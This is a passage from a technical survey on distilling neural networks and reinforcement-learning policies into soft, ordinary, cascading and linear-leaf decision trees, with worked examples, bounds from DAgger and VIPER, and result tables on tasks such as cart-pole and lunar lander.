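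These are accuracies on the true labels. The paper doesn't report how often the tree agreed with its teacher, but the accuracies limit the possible range. The tree and the network must have agreed on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test images on MNIST, and between 76.9% and 85.1% of the test set on Letter. Even the narrow MNIST range doesn't show whether the tree copied all of the network's mistakes or none of them, and someone investigating the network would most want to know about those mistakes.

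Later work on distillation between neural networks gives more reason to measure agreement directly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested students that had the same architecture as their teachers and so could in principle have copied them exactly. On small data sets, students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more accuracy, but agreement always fell short of 100%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a well-preserved score should not by itself count as evidence that distillation succeeded.

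### Matching the teacher's scores

Liu and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's logits, the scores it computes before the softmax, instead of its probabilities. In the dog example, the probabilities for "cow" and "car" differ by about a millionth, so they produce almost the same gradient at a leaf. The logits for the two classes differ by 6.9, a large difference for a student trained to match them.

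Matching logits is closely related to raising the temperature τ. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 derivation by Hinton and colleagues, which shows that at high temperatures, with scores centred on zero, the gradient for a student's score *z* is approximately (*z* − *v*)/(Nτ²), where *v* is the teacher's score. This is proportional to the gradient of the squared difference between the two scores. (Liu and colleagues describe N as the number of training examples, but it is the number of classes, because it comes from the softmax's sum over classes.) People who mix softened targets with labels usually multiply the soft part of the loss by τ², because the τ² in the denominator would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence as the temperature rises.

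Liu and colleagues used ordinary trees as students, with one feature per test. They grew the trees with the greedy CART algorithm, choosing splits that reduced the squared error in the logits. Each leaf stored the average logits of its examples, and a softmax converted these into probabilities. On MNIST, a student of depth 10 reached 86.55% accuracy, compared with 84.50% for the better of two CART trees trained on labels. On Connect4, the figures were 73.42% and 70.44%. Across both data sets and depths from 6 to 10, the students beat the better label-trained tree by 0.8 to 3.2 points, about the same as Frosst and Hinton's gain.

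The kind of tree affected accuracy far more than distillation did. At depth 8 on MNIST, the ordinary tree trained on its teacher's outputs reached 81.25%, about 15 points less than Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, although the two teachers were almost equally accurate. Each node in the ordinary tree tests one pixel, whereas each filter in the soft tree covers all 784.

### Smaller trees from a forest

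In *EDIT*, Yoo and Sael tried to make a distilled soft tree easier to read. Their teacher was a random forest of 100 decision trees, so the method doesn't require a neural network as the teacher. They started with a soft tree of depth 8 and removed nodes during training when the average probability of reaching them fell below 0.001. Their loss doesn't include Frosst and Hinton's penalty, which keeps neglected branches in use. On one data set, pruning removed half of the nodes after eight rounds of training and two-thirds after 52.

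They also tried three ways to reduce the number of features each node uses: penalizing large weights, training the full tree and then deleting the smallest weights and retraining, and switching off randomly chosen weights before training. The penalty worked worst, because a penalty strong enough to remove many weights also interfered with learning. The other two methods worked about equally well in most cases. Removing half the weights barely changed accuracy.

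Across eight data sets, the trees had between 6.4 and 498.4 times fewer parameters than the forests, and Yoo and Sael called the loss of accuracy minor. The count excludes the leaves and treats each test in an ordinary tree as one parameter. Yoo and Sael compared the full method with a plain soft tree, but every distilled version also removed nodes, so their results don't show how much the teacher contributed.

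### Results from 2025 and 2026

Soft trees are now one of several kinds of constrained student model. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distilled networks into circuits of logic gates, training the gates in a smoothed form and then converting them into hard ones. They argue that labels give these circuits a sparse error signal and soft targets give them a denser one. On 20 tabular tasks, distillation raised accuracy by up to 15%, but the benefit varied a lot between data sets, and some students did better than their teachers.

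Other researchers distil into boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) used large pretrained networks for tabular data as teachers. Students built with LightGBM, a standard boosting library, kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the teachers' AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They also ran about 26 times faster than the fastest teacher. These students meet the goal of compression, but a reader can't follow a sum of many trees as they could a single tree.

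*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) addresses a problem that also affects soft trees. Its teachers take labelled examples as part of their input, so they may repeat the label of any example they have been given. The remedy is to divide the data into parts and get the soft targets for each part from a teacher given only the other parts. An ordinary network that has memorised its training set causes the same problem, because its probabilities on that set are nearly all 0 or 1 and add little information to the labels.

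Greedy trees need a different way to use soft targets. For its comparison with distillation, *MotherTree* (2026) drew a label for each training example at random from the teacher's probabilities and added these labels to the original data. A picture that the teacher rates as 90% dog and 10% cat would be labeled "cat" one time in ten. A single draw loses most of the information about that picture, but across many similar pictures the labels match the teacher's proportions on average. For simplicity, the researchers used the same procedure for GradTree, even though it learns by gradient descent and could have used the probabilities directly.

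A teacher can also add less when the tree already does well without one. Shamir trained soft trees of depth 3 on the labels of seven medical data sets. Their average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for logistic regression and 0.89 for a random forest. Even if a teacher as good as the forest had raised the trees to its own level, their average AUC would have risen by only about 0.02.

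## Training the tree to copy a policy

Policies are harder to copy than classifiers because a policy's action changes its next input, while a classifier's answer for one image has no effect on which image comes next. If a mimic tree for the cart-pole task pushes the wrong way, the pole may lean further than it ever did under the teacher's control. The tree has no training examples of such a state, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which moves the pole even further from the states in its training data.

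### How mistakes compound

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the tree only on records of the teacher's own states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how badly this can go. Let ε be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher, measured on the states the teacher visits, and suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

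cost of the student ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

With an error of 0.001 per step over 500 steps, the student is expected to depart from the teacher 0.5 times. After a departure, it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost at every remaining step, of which there could be nearly 500. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 500 = 250, half the highest possible cost.

Most students will do better than this, but errors compound in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. If the model had an error rate of 0.001 when given the correct previous output, and always received that output, it would make an average of 0.5 mistakes in 500 predictions. If it had to rely on its own previous outputs, it would make about 92 mistakes on average, according to Kääriäinen's formula.

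### Running the student and querying the teacher

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects training examples from the states that the student itself reaches:

1. Let the teacher act, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Query the teacher for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
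4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that performs best on validation.

The corresponding bound is

cost of the student ≤ cost of the teacher + uTε + a constant

The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the middle term is 1 × 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, compared with 250 for behaviour cloning.

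This comparison depends on several assumptions. The constant doesn't grow with T, but it could easily be larger than 0.5. The two values of ε also measure different things. In DAgger's bound, ε is the average error of the best single student on the states from all the rounds. These states are more varied than the teacher's own and may be harder for a small tree to fit, so ε may be higher. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex training loss, which has a single lowest point.

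The most important term is u, which is small when the teacher can recover from a student's mistake within a few steps. But if one wrong push makes the pole fall and loses all the remaining reward, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound 250 again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear students instead of trees. In a kart-racing game, the student learned to steer from a human driver. Training on more of the human's laps didn't make the student fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A student trained only on the teacher's games often got stuck against obstacles. Students trained with DAgger encountered those positions during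 training and learned to get out of them.

A neural teacher suits DAgger well because it can easily label any number of states. However, it may choose bad actions in states it rarely encountered during its own training, and the tree will then learn those actions.

### Actions, probabilities or values

The teacher's chosen action is the simplest thing to copy, and every policy provides one. It serves as a class label, which is the same whether the teacher strongly preferred pushing left or was almost indifferent.

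Action probabilities preserve this difference and serve as soft targets. The loss for a soft tree is the same as for a classifier, with actions in place of classes.

Some networks estimate action values instead. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network's policy from then on. (These values are unrelated to the leaf probabilities Q_ℓk in the previous section.) Deep Q-networks (DQNs) output one value per action and select the action with the highest value.

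A tree can learn action values by regression, but this can work badly when the tree is small. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, tested it on cart-pole, with a maximum return of 200. Their regression trees never averaged more than 26.4, even with 63 nodes, while trees of that size trained on the chosen actions averaged 190.8. A likely reason is that action values mostly reflect how good the state is. If two actions have values of 100 and 99 in one state and 20 and 21 in another, a regression tree reduces its error most by separating the good state from the bad one, but the policy depends only on the difference of 1 between the actions in each state.

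Another option is to convert the values into probabilities with a softmax. Values of 100 and 99 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. But these probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the values would be 1,000 and 990, and the first action would get a probability of 0.99995, even though the best policy would be the same. A temperature can correct for this, as it does with a classifier's soft targets.

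### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. In Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the algorithm VIPER uses action values to concentrate on the states where mistakes are expensive. It follows DAgger's steps but gives each state the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the teacher and the minimum is over all the actions. This is the reward that would be lost by taking the worst action once.

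Suppose the pole is nearly upright and the two pushes have values of 180 and 179, so the state's weight is 1. In another state the pole is about to fall, the values are 150 and 10, and the weight is 140. Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new data set from the collected states in proportion to their weights, so the second state appears about 140 times as often as the first. It then grows an ordinary tree with CART. If the teacher provides only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as values. The weights then reflect how much more likely the teacher is to choose one action than another, which isn't necessarily how much a mistake would reduce future reward.

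Bastani and colleagues constructed a task to show why counting disagreements can mislead: the student that agrees most with the teacher earns no reward. The student must either always go left or always go right. Always going left disagrees with the teacher in only a small share of steps, which shrinks as the episode gets longer, but earns nothing. Always going right earns almost as much as the teacher despite disagreeing in a substantial share of steps.

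They also proved a bound in which the weights replace the factor u. The bound stays proportional to T as long as the student is accurate in the critical states. But the proof needs a convex loss, and a decision tree's loss isn't convex. Neither this guarantee nor DAgger's covers trees, so VIPER is a heuristic based on the theory.

VIPER worked well on small tasks. Its trees, with fewer than 1,000 nodes, earned perfect scores on cart-pole, a toy version of the video game Pong, and Atari Pong with the positions and speeds supplied as numbers. They were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's trees, which helped the researchers formally verify the trees' behaviour. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

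### The policy improvement criterion

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree would choose a different one. Suppose three actions have values of 100, 99 and 10. Choosing the second loses 1 and choosing the third loses 90, but VIPER gives the state a weight of 90 and treats both choices as equally wrong. Li and colleagues instead give each action its own cost, based on its advantage:

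A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the teacher always takes the action with the highest estimated value, that action has an advantage of 0, and the other two actions in this example have advantages of −1 and −90.

The method is based on an identity from reinforcement learning. The student's return equals the teacher's return plus the total advantage, under the teacher's values, of every action the student takes. The returns and the total advantage are discounted, which gives later steps less weight. A student that chooses actions with high advantages should therefore get a high return.

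The identity applies to the states the student tree visits, but Li and colleagues wanted to use only the teacher's records. An exact correction would weight each state by how much more often the student visits it than the teacher does. They omitted it because they reasoned that a large enough tree would behave almost like the teacher and so visit nearly the same states. For smaller trees, they added a fixed penalty for each disagreement with the teacher, to keep the tree's behavior closer to the teacher's.

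The method builds ordinary trees from these costs, one split at a time. The total cost often can't distinguish between splits, because it changes only when at least one side of a split gets a different action from the parent node. The method therefore scores each split by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the cost is spread over the actions. This score can favor a split that makes the right action clearer even before any action changes.

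The table gives average returns on cart-pole over ten runs for trees trained only on the teacher's records. "Offline VIPER" uses VIPER's weights but never runs the tree to collect new states.

| Maximum nodes | Behaviour cloning | Offline VIPER | Advantage only | Advantage and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
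| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Trees with three nodes did very badly when trained on advantages alone, as expected if small trees drift away from the teacher's states. Adding the penalty fixed most of this. Li and colleagues report the highest return in 15 of 18 settings across three tasks, but they counted the best of four versions of their method and chose the penalty's strength by return. The version in the last column beat all three rival methods in 10 settings and tied in one, which is still an improvement but a much less consistent one.

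They also questioned whether DAgger's extra data helps when the aim is to explain the teacher. The student's mistakes lead to states that the teacher might never encounter, and these can change the tree's structure. On Atari Pong, with trees limited to 80 nodes, they measured the distance between the states visited by each tree and by the teacher. The distance was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for their method combined with offline VIPER, although the two earned similar returns. Offline VIPER alone also stayed close to the teacher's states but lost with a score of −7.6, whereas VIPER scored the maximum of 21.

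Later work with ordinary trees shows that their performance depends heavily on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. Most trees performed about as well as their teachers, but those for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated walking robots, scored much lower. The researchers thought the limit on leaves was probably responsible. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the teacher had overfitted.

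### Using these methods with soft trees

VIPER and the policy improvement criterion both use ordinary trees, but the underlying ideas don't require them. DAgger needs only a student that can learn from a growing data set, so a soft tree would work. A soft tree's loss isn't convex either, though, so DAgger's guarantee wouldn't apply.

VIPER's weights are easy to add to a soft tree, because each state's loss can be multiplied by its weight. However, the leaves' probabilities would then no longer reflect how often the teacher takes each action. Suppose a leaf receives 100 calm states in which the teacher pushes left, each with a weight of 1, and one critical state in which it pushes right, with a weight of 140. If all of them reach the leaf with equal probability, training moves the leaf's probability of "push right" towards 140/240, or 58%. The tree would then push right in all 101 states,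 although the teacher does so in only one. Weighting may be sensible for a tree that will replace the teacher, but it gives a false picture of what the teacher usually does.

The advantage criterion suits soft trees even better. A soft tree's action probabilities change smoothly during training, so gradient descent can improve the average advantage directly, without an entropy-based score for splits. The method would still rely on the approximation involving the teacher's states, so it would probably still need the penalty.

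The experiments on soft trees have mostly used simpler methods.

### Soft trees for Mario

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) copied a neural policy for a Mario game into soft trees of fixed depth. As *Weekly Readings #14* (2020) describes the experiment, each frame became a 10 × 10 grid of numbers for object types, such as 0 for empty space and 11 for ground. The trees learned from the policy's action probabilities, using Frosst and Hinton's loss and balance penalty. Each filter had one weight per cell, so the researchers could display it as a heat map over the screen and look for the areas that influenced the action.

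*Weekly Readings #14* found the interpretations only partly convincing and objected that the number codes put the objects in an arbitrary order. The order matters because a cell's contribution to a node's score is its weight times its code, so ground always counts 11 times as much as an object coded 1. A single node can't respond strongly to an object coded 5 while treating empty space and ground alike. Giving each type of object its own yes-or-no feature would avoid this, but each filter would then need several weights per cell.

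The trees also played significantly worse than the policy they copied. Saulières describes a compromise in which deeper trees come closer to the teacher's performance but are harder to interpret. *Weekly Readings #14* calls the improvement with depth slight. A heat map from such a tree may therefore reflect the tree's poorer play as much as the teacher's behaviour.

### Soft trees for cart-pole and other control tasks

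In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) had more success with an easier task. Their cart-pole teacher was a DQN with 38,531 parameters that earned the maximum return of 200 in all 100 test episodes. They recorded it for 750 episodes and balanced the data so that each action appeared equally often, which left 148,452 examples. They then trained soft and ordinary trees of depths 2 to 9 by behaviour cloning and left DAgger to future work.

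Over 100 test episodes, the soft trees of depths 2 to 5 and 7 matched the teacher within the margin of error, as did the ordinary trees of every depth except 3. The smallest soft tree to average 200 had a depth of 3 and, by the researchers' count, 52 parameters, about 1/740 as many as the teacher. But the smallest ordinary tree to average 200 had only three inner nodes, each with one feature and one threshold. It is the same size as the example controller at the start of this report, and would be much easier to follow than the soft tree's seven filters.

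The trees managed this without DAgger, even though letting the pole fall can lose a lot of reward. This may be because mistakes in this task are easy to correct. Every episode started with the pole almost upright, and a later push can usually correct a wrong one before the pole falls.

On the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the soft trees did worse. The teacher averaged −154, losing one point per step until the car reached the top. Every soft tree had a lower average, although the depth-5 tree was within the margin of error. Ordinary trees of depth 7 or more matched the teacher or did slightly better, but they used at least 330 parameters, compared with 190 for the depth-5 soft tree.

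In a car-racing game with 96 × 96 pixel images, the soft trees failed to complete the task. Dahlin and colleagues don't explain why, but too little data may have been a problem. A single soft node needs 9,217 parameters for images of that size, and the data for each track had 2,310 to 3,320 examples. Ordinary trees of depth 16 or more matched the teacher on the individual tracks. However, the car always started at the same point with zero speed, so an accurate tree could follow almost the same route as the teacher without learning to recover from mistakes.

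### Soft trees that control home energy

Small policy trees are also used in home energy systems, whose owners may want to know why the system switches something on. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, credit Gokhale and colleagues' *Distill2Explain* (2024) with introducing soft-tree distillation to this field. They object that the existing method uses a full tree, which has to be equally deep everywhere, even where the teacher's behaviour is simple. They also object that training all the nodes at once can be unstable, because a change near the root alters which states reach every node below. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees* (2024) reports similar instability in soft trees trained without a teacher,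 directly on the costs of running a home battery.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues' solution is to grow the soft tree one node at a time:

1. Train a single soft node with two leaves on all the recorded states, so that the leaves match the teacher's distribution over actions as closely as possible.
2. Fix this node and divide the states between its two branches.
3. For each leaf, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the leaf's distribution and the teacher's.
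4. Replace the leaf with the largest divergence by a new soft node with two leaves, and train them only on the states that reached the old leaf.
5. Fix the new node, divide its states, and repeat from step 3 until the tree has the permitted number of nodes.

Suppose there are two actions, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in every state that reaches leaf A. If the leaf has learned the same distribution, its divergence is zero and it doesn't need to be split. In half of the states that reach leaf B, the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and in the other half they are 0.1 and 0.9. The leaf can only learn the average, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.51 per state. The next node therefore goes to leaf B, where it can separate the two groups. A full tree with seven inner nodes always has a depth of 3, while a tree grown this way can have a depth of up to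 7 on one side and end after a single test on the other.

The teacher was a DQN that controlled a simulated heat pump. It received the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and chose one of five power levels. Its reward fell as discomfort and electricity costs rose. The researchers trained the teacher and the trees on two months of data and tested them on another 14 days. They compared full and asymmetric trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 inner nodes.

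With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees earned average daily rewards closer to the teacher's than full trees of the same size did. They also approached the teacher's performance more quickly as nodes were added. The paper shows these results in boxplots without giving the average rewards as numbers, so it is hard to tell how much an owner would save or how many nodes a tree needs to match the teacher. The test covers only one building and two weeks of weather.

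Growing the tree node by node gives up one of the main reasons for making it soft, which is that all its nodes can be trained together. As in greedy methods such as CART, training the lower nodes cannot change the root. A soft node can still test a weighted sum of features, but Van Puyvelde and colleagues keep only the feature with the largest weight after training. A possible compromise is to grow the tree this way and then briefly train all its nodes together, although that could bring back some of the instability the researchers wanted to avoid.

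## Trees whose features or outputs depend on the branch taken

In a plain soft tree, the branch an input takes determines only which filters and leaf come next. Every filter weights the same raw inputs, and every leaf stores a fixed output. This can make the tree much larger than the policy it copies. The tree has to learn a rule several times if the policy applies it after several different calculations, and it has to approximate a smoothly varying output, such as a steering angle, in small steps.

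Two kinds of tree make later computation depend on the branch taken. A cascading decision tree computes new features on each branch and tests them in a second tree. A tree with linear leaves computes its output as a weighted sum of the inputs, with different weights at each leaf. Both can use fewer nodes, but the remaining parts are harder to read.

### Repeated parts in a lunar-lander controller

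Ding and colleagues designed the cascading tree after studying a hand-written controller for the lunar-lander task. The controller receives eight numbers describing the spacecraft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contact, and chooses one of four actions. It first calculates two quantities, "angle-to-do" and "hover-to-do", using formulas that depend on the situation, and then chooses the action from these two quantities alone. When Ding and colleagues wrote the controller as an ordinary decision tree, the part that chooses the action and one of the parts that calculate the quantities each appeared on several branches.

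A simpler controller with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Let *h* be the lander's height and *v* its vertical speed, which is negative when it falls. In the air, the controller calculates *f* = −*v* − 0.5*h*, which is high when the lander is falling too fast for its height. Once a leg touches the ground, the controller calculates *f* = −*v* instead. In both cases, it fires the main engine if *f* is above 0.1. In the air at a height of 1 and a speed of −0.8, *f* is 0.3, so the engine fires.

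A plain tree needs one node for leg contact and a separate engine test on each branch. A cascading tree needs the contact node, two formulas for *f* and one shared engine test. This saves almost nothing here, but if the choice of action took seven nodes, the plain tree would repeat all seven on every branch.

### How a cascading tree computes

A cascading tree processes an input *x* in four steps:

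1. A feature tree of depth d₁ routes *x* to its leaves, exactly as a plain soft tree would.
2. Leaf ℓ of the feature tree calculates K new features, *f* = T_ℓ *x*. The matrix T_ℓ has K rows and one column for each of the R inputs, so each feature is a weighted sum of the inputs.
3. A decision tree of depth d₂, shared by all the leaves of the feature tree, routes *f*. Node *m* computes its branch probability as σ(*w′*_m · *f* + *b′*_m).
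4. The leaf of the decision tree supplies a fixed distribution over the actions.

The probability of a complete path is the product of the path probabilities in the two trees. To make a prediction, Ding and colleagues take the most probable leaf of the feature tree, calculate the features at that leaf, and then take the most probable leaf of the decision tree.

Because *f* is a weighted sum of the inputs, a test on *f* is also a test on *x*, with the filter *w′*_m T_ℓ. A cascading tree is therefore equivalent to a plain soft tree of depth d₁ + d₂ whose lower nodes share parameters. It can represent only functions that the plain tree can also represent, but it can store some of those functions more compactly.

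### When the cascade saves parameters

Ding and colleagues explain the saving as a matrix factorisation. Suppose a tree needs M filters over R inputs, and let W be the matrix with one filter in each row. The cascade replaces it with a product:

W = W′T

Here T turns the R inputs into K features, and W′ holds the M filters over those features. W contains MR numbers, while W′ and T together contain MK + KR. The product is smaller when

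K < MR/(M + R)

With seven filters and eight inputs, the limit is 56/15, or about 3.7 features. Three features would need fewer than 56 numbers, but four would need 60.

This condition counts T only once, although each leaf of the feature tree has its own version, and it omits the benefit of sharing W′ among those leaves. If the feature tree has L leaves and the decision tree has M inner nodes, the cascade replaces LMR numbers with MK + LKR, so it saves numbers when K < LMR/(M + LR). With four leaves, the limit in the example rises from 3.7 to 5.7, so a cascade with four features saves numbers.

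The factorisation keeps the tree's expressivity only for some trees, contrary to what Ding and colleagues say. With K features, all the filters below a given leaf of the feature tree must be mixtures of the same K weighted sums. The limit MR/(M + R) is always smaller than both M and R, so any K below it rules out some sets of filters. The factorisation suits the lunar-lander controller because that controller bases its choice on two quantities, which a neural policy may not do.

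The full parameter count is

(R + 1)(2^d₁ − 1) + KR · 2^d₁ + (K + 1)(2^d₂ − 1) + O · 2^d₂

where O is the number of actions. The paper's example has R = 8, K = 4 and O = 4, and compares a cascade of depth 2+3 (a feature tree of depth 2 and a decision tree of depth 3) with a plain soft tree of depth 5.

| Part | Plain soft tree | Cascading tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that test raw inputs | 31 × 9 = 279 | 3 × 9 = 27 |
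| Weights that define the features | 0 | 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 |
| Nodes that test features | 0 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| Scores at the final leaves | 32 × 4 = 128 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Total | 407 | 222 |

The cascade has 45% fewer parameters than the plain tree. Ding and colleagues report only about 35% because, as mentioned earlier, their total for the plain tree is wrong. Their total matches a count of 16 leaves instead of 32. Just over half of the saving (96 of 185 parameters) comes from storing fewer leaf distributions, not from the features.

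### How accurately cascading trees imitate

Ding and colleagues tested the design in 2020 by training trees on 10,000 recorded episodes each of cart-pole and lunar lander. They used two features (K = 2) and five training runs per setting. Accuracy here is the share of states in which the tree's action matches the teacher's. All figures are for trees that are still soft, and both kinds lose accuracy when converted to single-feature rules.

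| Task | Tree | Depth | Parameters | Accuracy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Soft | 2 | 23 | 94.1% | 500 |
| Cart-pole | Soft | 4 | 107 | 94.3% | 500 |
| Cart-pole | Cascading | 1+2 | 38 | 95.4% | 500 |
| Cart-pole | Cascading | 2+2 | 64 | 96.6% | 500 |
| Lunar lander | Soft | 5 | 407 | 87.6% | 191 |
| Lunar lander | Soft | 7 | 1,655 | 88.9% | 194 |
| Lunar lander | Cascading | 2+2 | 116 | 88.2% | 107 |
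| Lunar lander | Cascading | 3+2 | 216 | 90.4% | 200 |

On lunar lander, the cascade of depth 3+2 has less than a seventh as many parameters as the deepest soft tree and is at least as accurate. It scored 1.5 points higher, but that lead is less certain because its accuracy varied by ±1.7 points between runs. The returns varied by more than 100 points, which is too much to rank the best trees. On cart-pole, every tree earned the maximum return, including a soft tree with only 23 parameters. The cascades agreed with the teacher slightly more often, but the smallest soft tree would be enough for someone who only wanted a small controller.

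The teachers in these tests were hand-written heuristics, not neural networks. For lunar lander, the teacher was the same kind of heuristic controller whose repeated parts had inspired the cascade, so the test favoured the new design. The results show that a cascade can compactly copy a policy with shared intermediate quantities, but not that neural policies have such quantities or that a cascade would find them.

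### Reading a cascading tree

A cascade has fewer parameters in total than a plain soft tree, but explaining one decision can take more of them. In the lunar-lander cascade of depth 3+2, one path contains 53 parameters: three filters over the raw inputs (27), two feature formulas (16), two tests on the features (6) and a leaf distribution (4). A plain soft tree of depth 5 needs 49. The cascade mainly helps someone who wants to understand the whole policy, because they have to read the decision tree only once.

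The reader also has to work out what each feature means. Ding and colleagues trained one cascade on the mountain-car task without a teacher, and it learned a feature that combined the car's position and velocity. They suggested that the feature might estimate either the car's future position or its previous one, but the weights alone weren't enough to tell which.

When a cascade has two or more features, their formulas aren't unique. If one cascade uses features *f*₁ and *f*₂, another could use *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂ and, with adjusted weights in its decision tree, give exactly the same outputs. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore be one of many equivalent choices.

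Ding and colleagues also describe larger cascades, with several feature trees in sequence or side by side. They left these out of their experiments to keep the trees interpretable.

### A linear leaf for steering

A tree with linear leaves keeps the raw inputs at its nodes and puts the extra computation at the end of the path. Consider a controller that keeps a car in its lane, with made-up weights. Let *y* be the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, and ψ the angle by which it points to the right of the lane, in radians. The tree has one test, whether the speed is above 20 metres per second, and two leaves:

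- Slower: steering angle = −0.05*y* − 0.6ψ
- Faster: steering angle = −0.02*y* − 0.3ψ

A negative steering angle turns the car left. At 15 metres per second, a car 0.4 metres right of centre and pointing 0.05 radians to the right gets a steering angle of −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees to the left. If it drifts another 10 centimetres to the right, the angle becomes −0.055 radians.

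A tree with constant leaves and yes-or-no tests can output only as many angles as it has leaves. If *y* ranges from −1 to 1 metre and ψ from −0.1 to 0.1 radians, the slower leaf's output ranges from −0.11 to 0.11 radians. Matching that output to within 0.005 radians would take at least 22 constant leaves, and probably many more, because single-feature tests can only approximate the slanted boundaries between regions with different values.

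The linear leaf shows how the steering changes as the car drifts. The output alone is less helpful, since −0.05 radians could also come from a car that is a metre off centre and pointing straight ahead. It is also worth checking the boundaries between leaves, where the output can jump. If the car in the example speeds up past 20 metres per second, its steering angle jumps from −0.05 to −0.023 radians.

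### Linear Model U-trees

*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for copying a reinforcement-learning network, in this case a DQN, into trees with linear leaves. Each action has its own tree, which learns the DQN's values for that action. Each leaf estimates the value as a weighted sum of the state's features plus a constant, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

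The inner nodes make ordinary yes-or-no tests, and gradient descent adjusts only the leaves. Training works in batches:

1. Let the teacher act, with some random actions for exploration, and record its estimated value for each action taken.
2. Send each record to a leaf of that action's tree and update the leaf's weights.
3. If a leaf's predictions don't improve enough, split it where the teacher's values vary least within the two new groups.
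4. Give the new leaves their parent's weights, update them and collect another batch.

Liu and colleagues argued that linear leaves would make trees smaller and therefore more interpretable. Their comparison included M5, an older algorithm that can build trees with either constant or linear leaves. On cart-pole, linear leaves reduced M5's tree from about 615 leaves to 155 and lowered its average error. On mountain car, they reduced the tree from about 780 leaves to 240. But on Flappy Bird, a game with image inputs, they increased it from about 226 leaves to 413, though the error was lower.

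The Linear Model U-trees played better than the other mimics. On cart-pole they scored 147.9, against 175.5 for the DQN and 100.5 for a CART tree. M5 with linear leaves scored only 50.0, so linear leaves weren't enough to produce a good policy. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data, because the CART and M5 trees gave equal weight to poor actions from early in the teacher's training.

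The U-trees were fairly large, though. The cart-pole model had about 416 leaves, each with four weights and a constant, or more than 2,000 numbers before counting the tests. To explain a push to the left, a reader has to follow a path in each of the two trees and compare the linear functions at the ends. Liu and colleagues' example rules gave the average value of each action in a region instead of these functions. This made the rules easier to follow but left out the detail that linear leaves add.

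A later test was much less favourable. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two DQNs that both earned the maximum of 500 on cart-pole. The U-trees that copied the first DQN earned between 15 and 19, slightly less than the 21 that random actions earned. Those that copied the second earned between 54 and 75. The second DQN was more robust, meaning it could tolerate larger random errors in its action values. Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees' mistakes lead to states where the less robust DQN has no reliable policy to copy.

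They also pruned the finished trees. Using new data, they removed a group of leaves whenever a single linear model higher in the tree had a smaller error. This removed 28% to 47% of the leaves on cart-pole, and across three tasks the value estimates improved or stayed about as accurate. On the tasks they chose, which did not include the lander, many of the splits were therefore unnecessary for matching the teacher's values. But pruning had a mixed effect on return, so matching those values didn't ensure good play.

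### How many inputs each leaf should use

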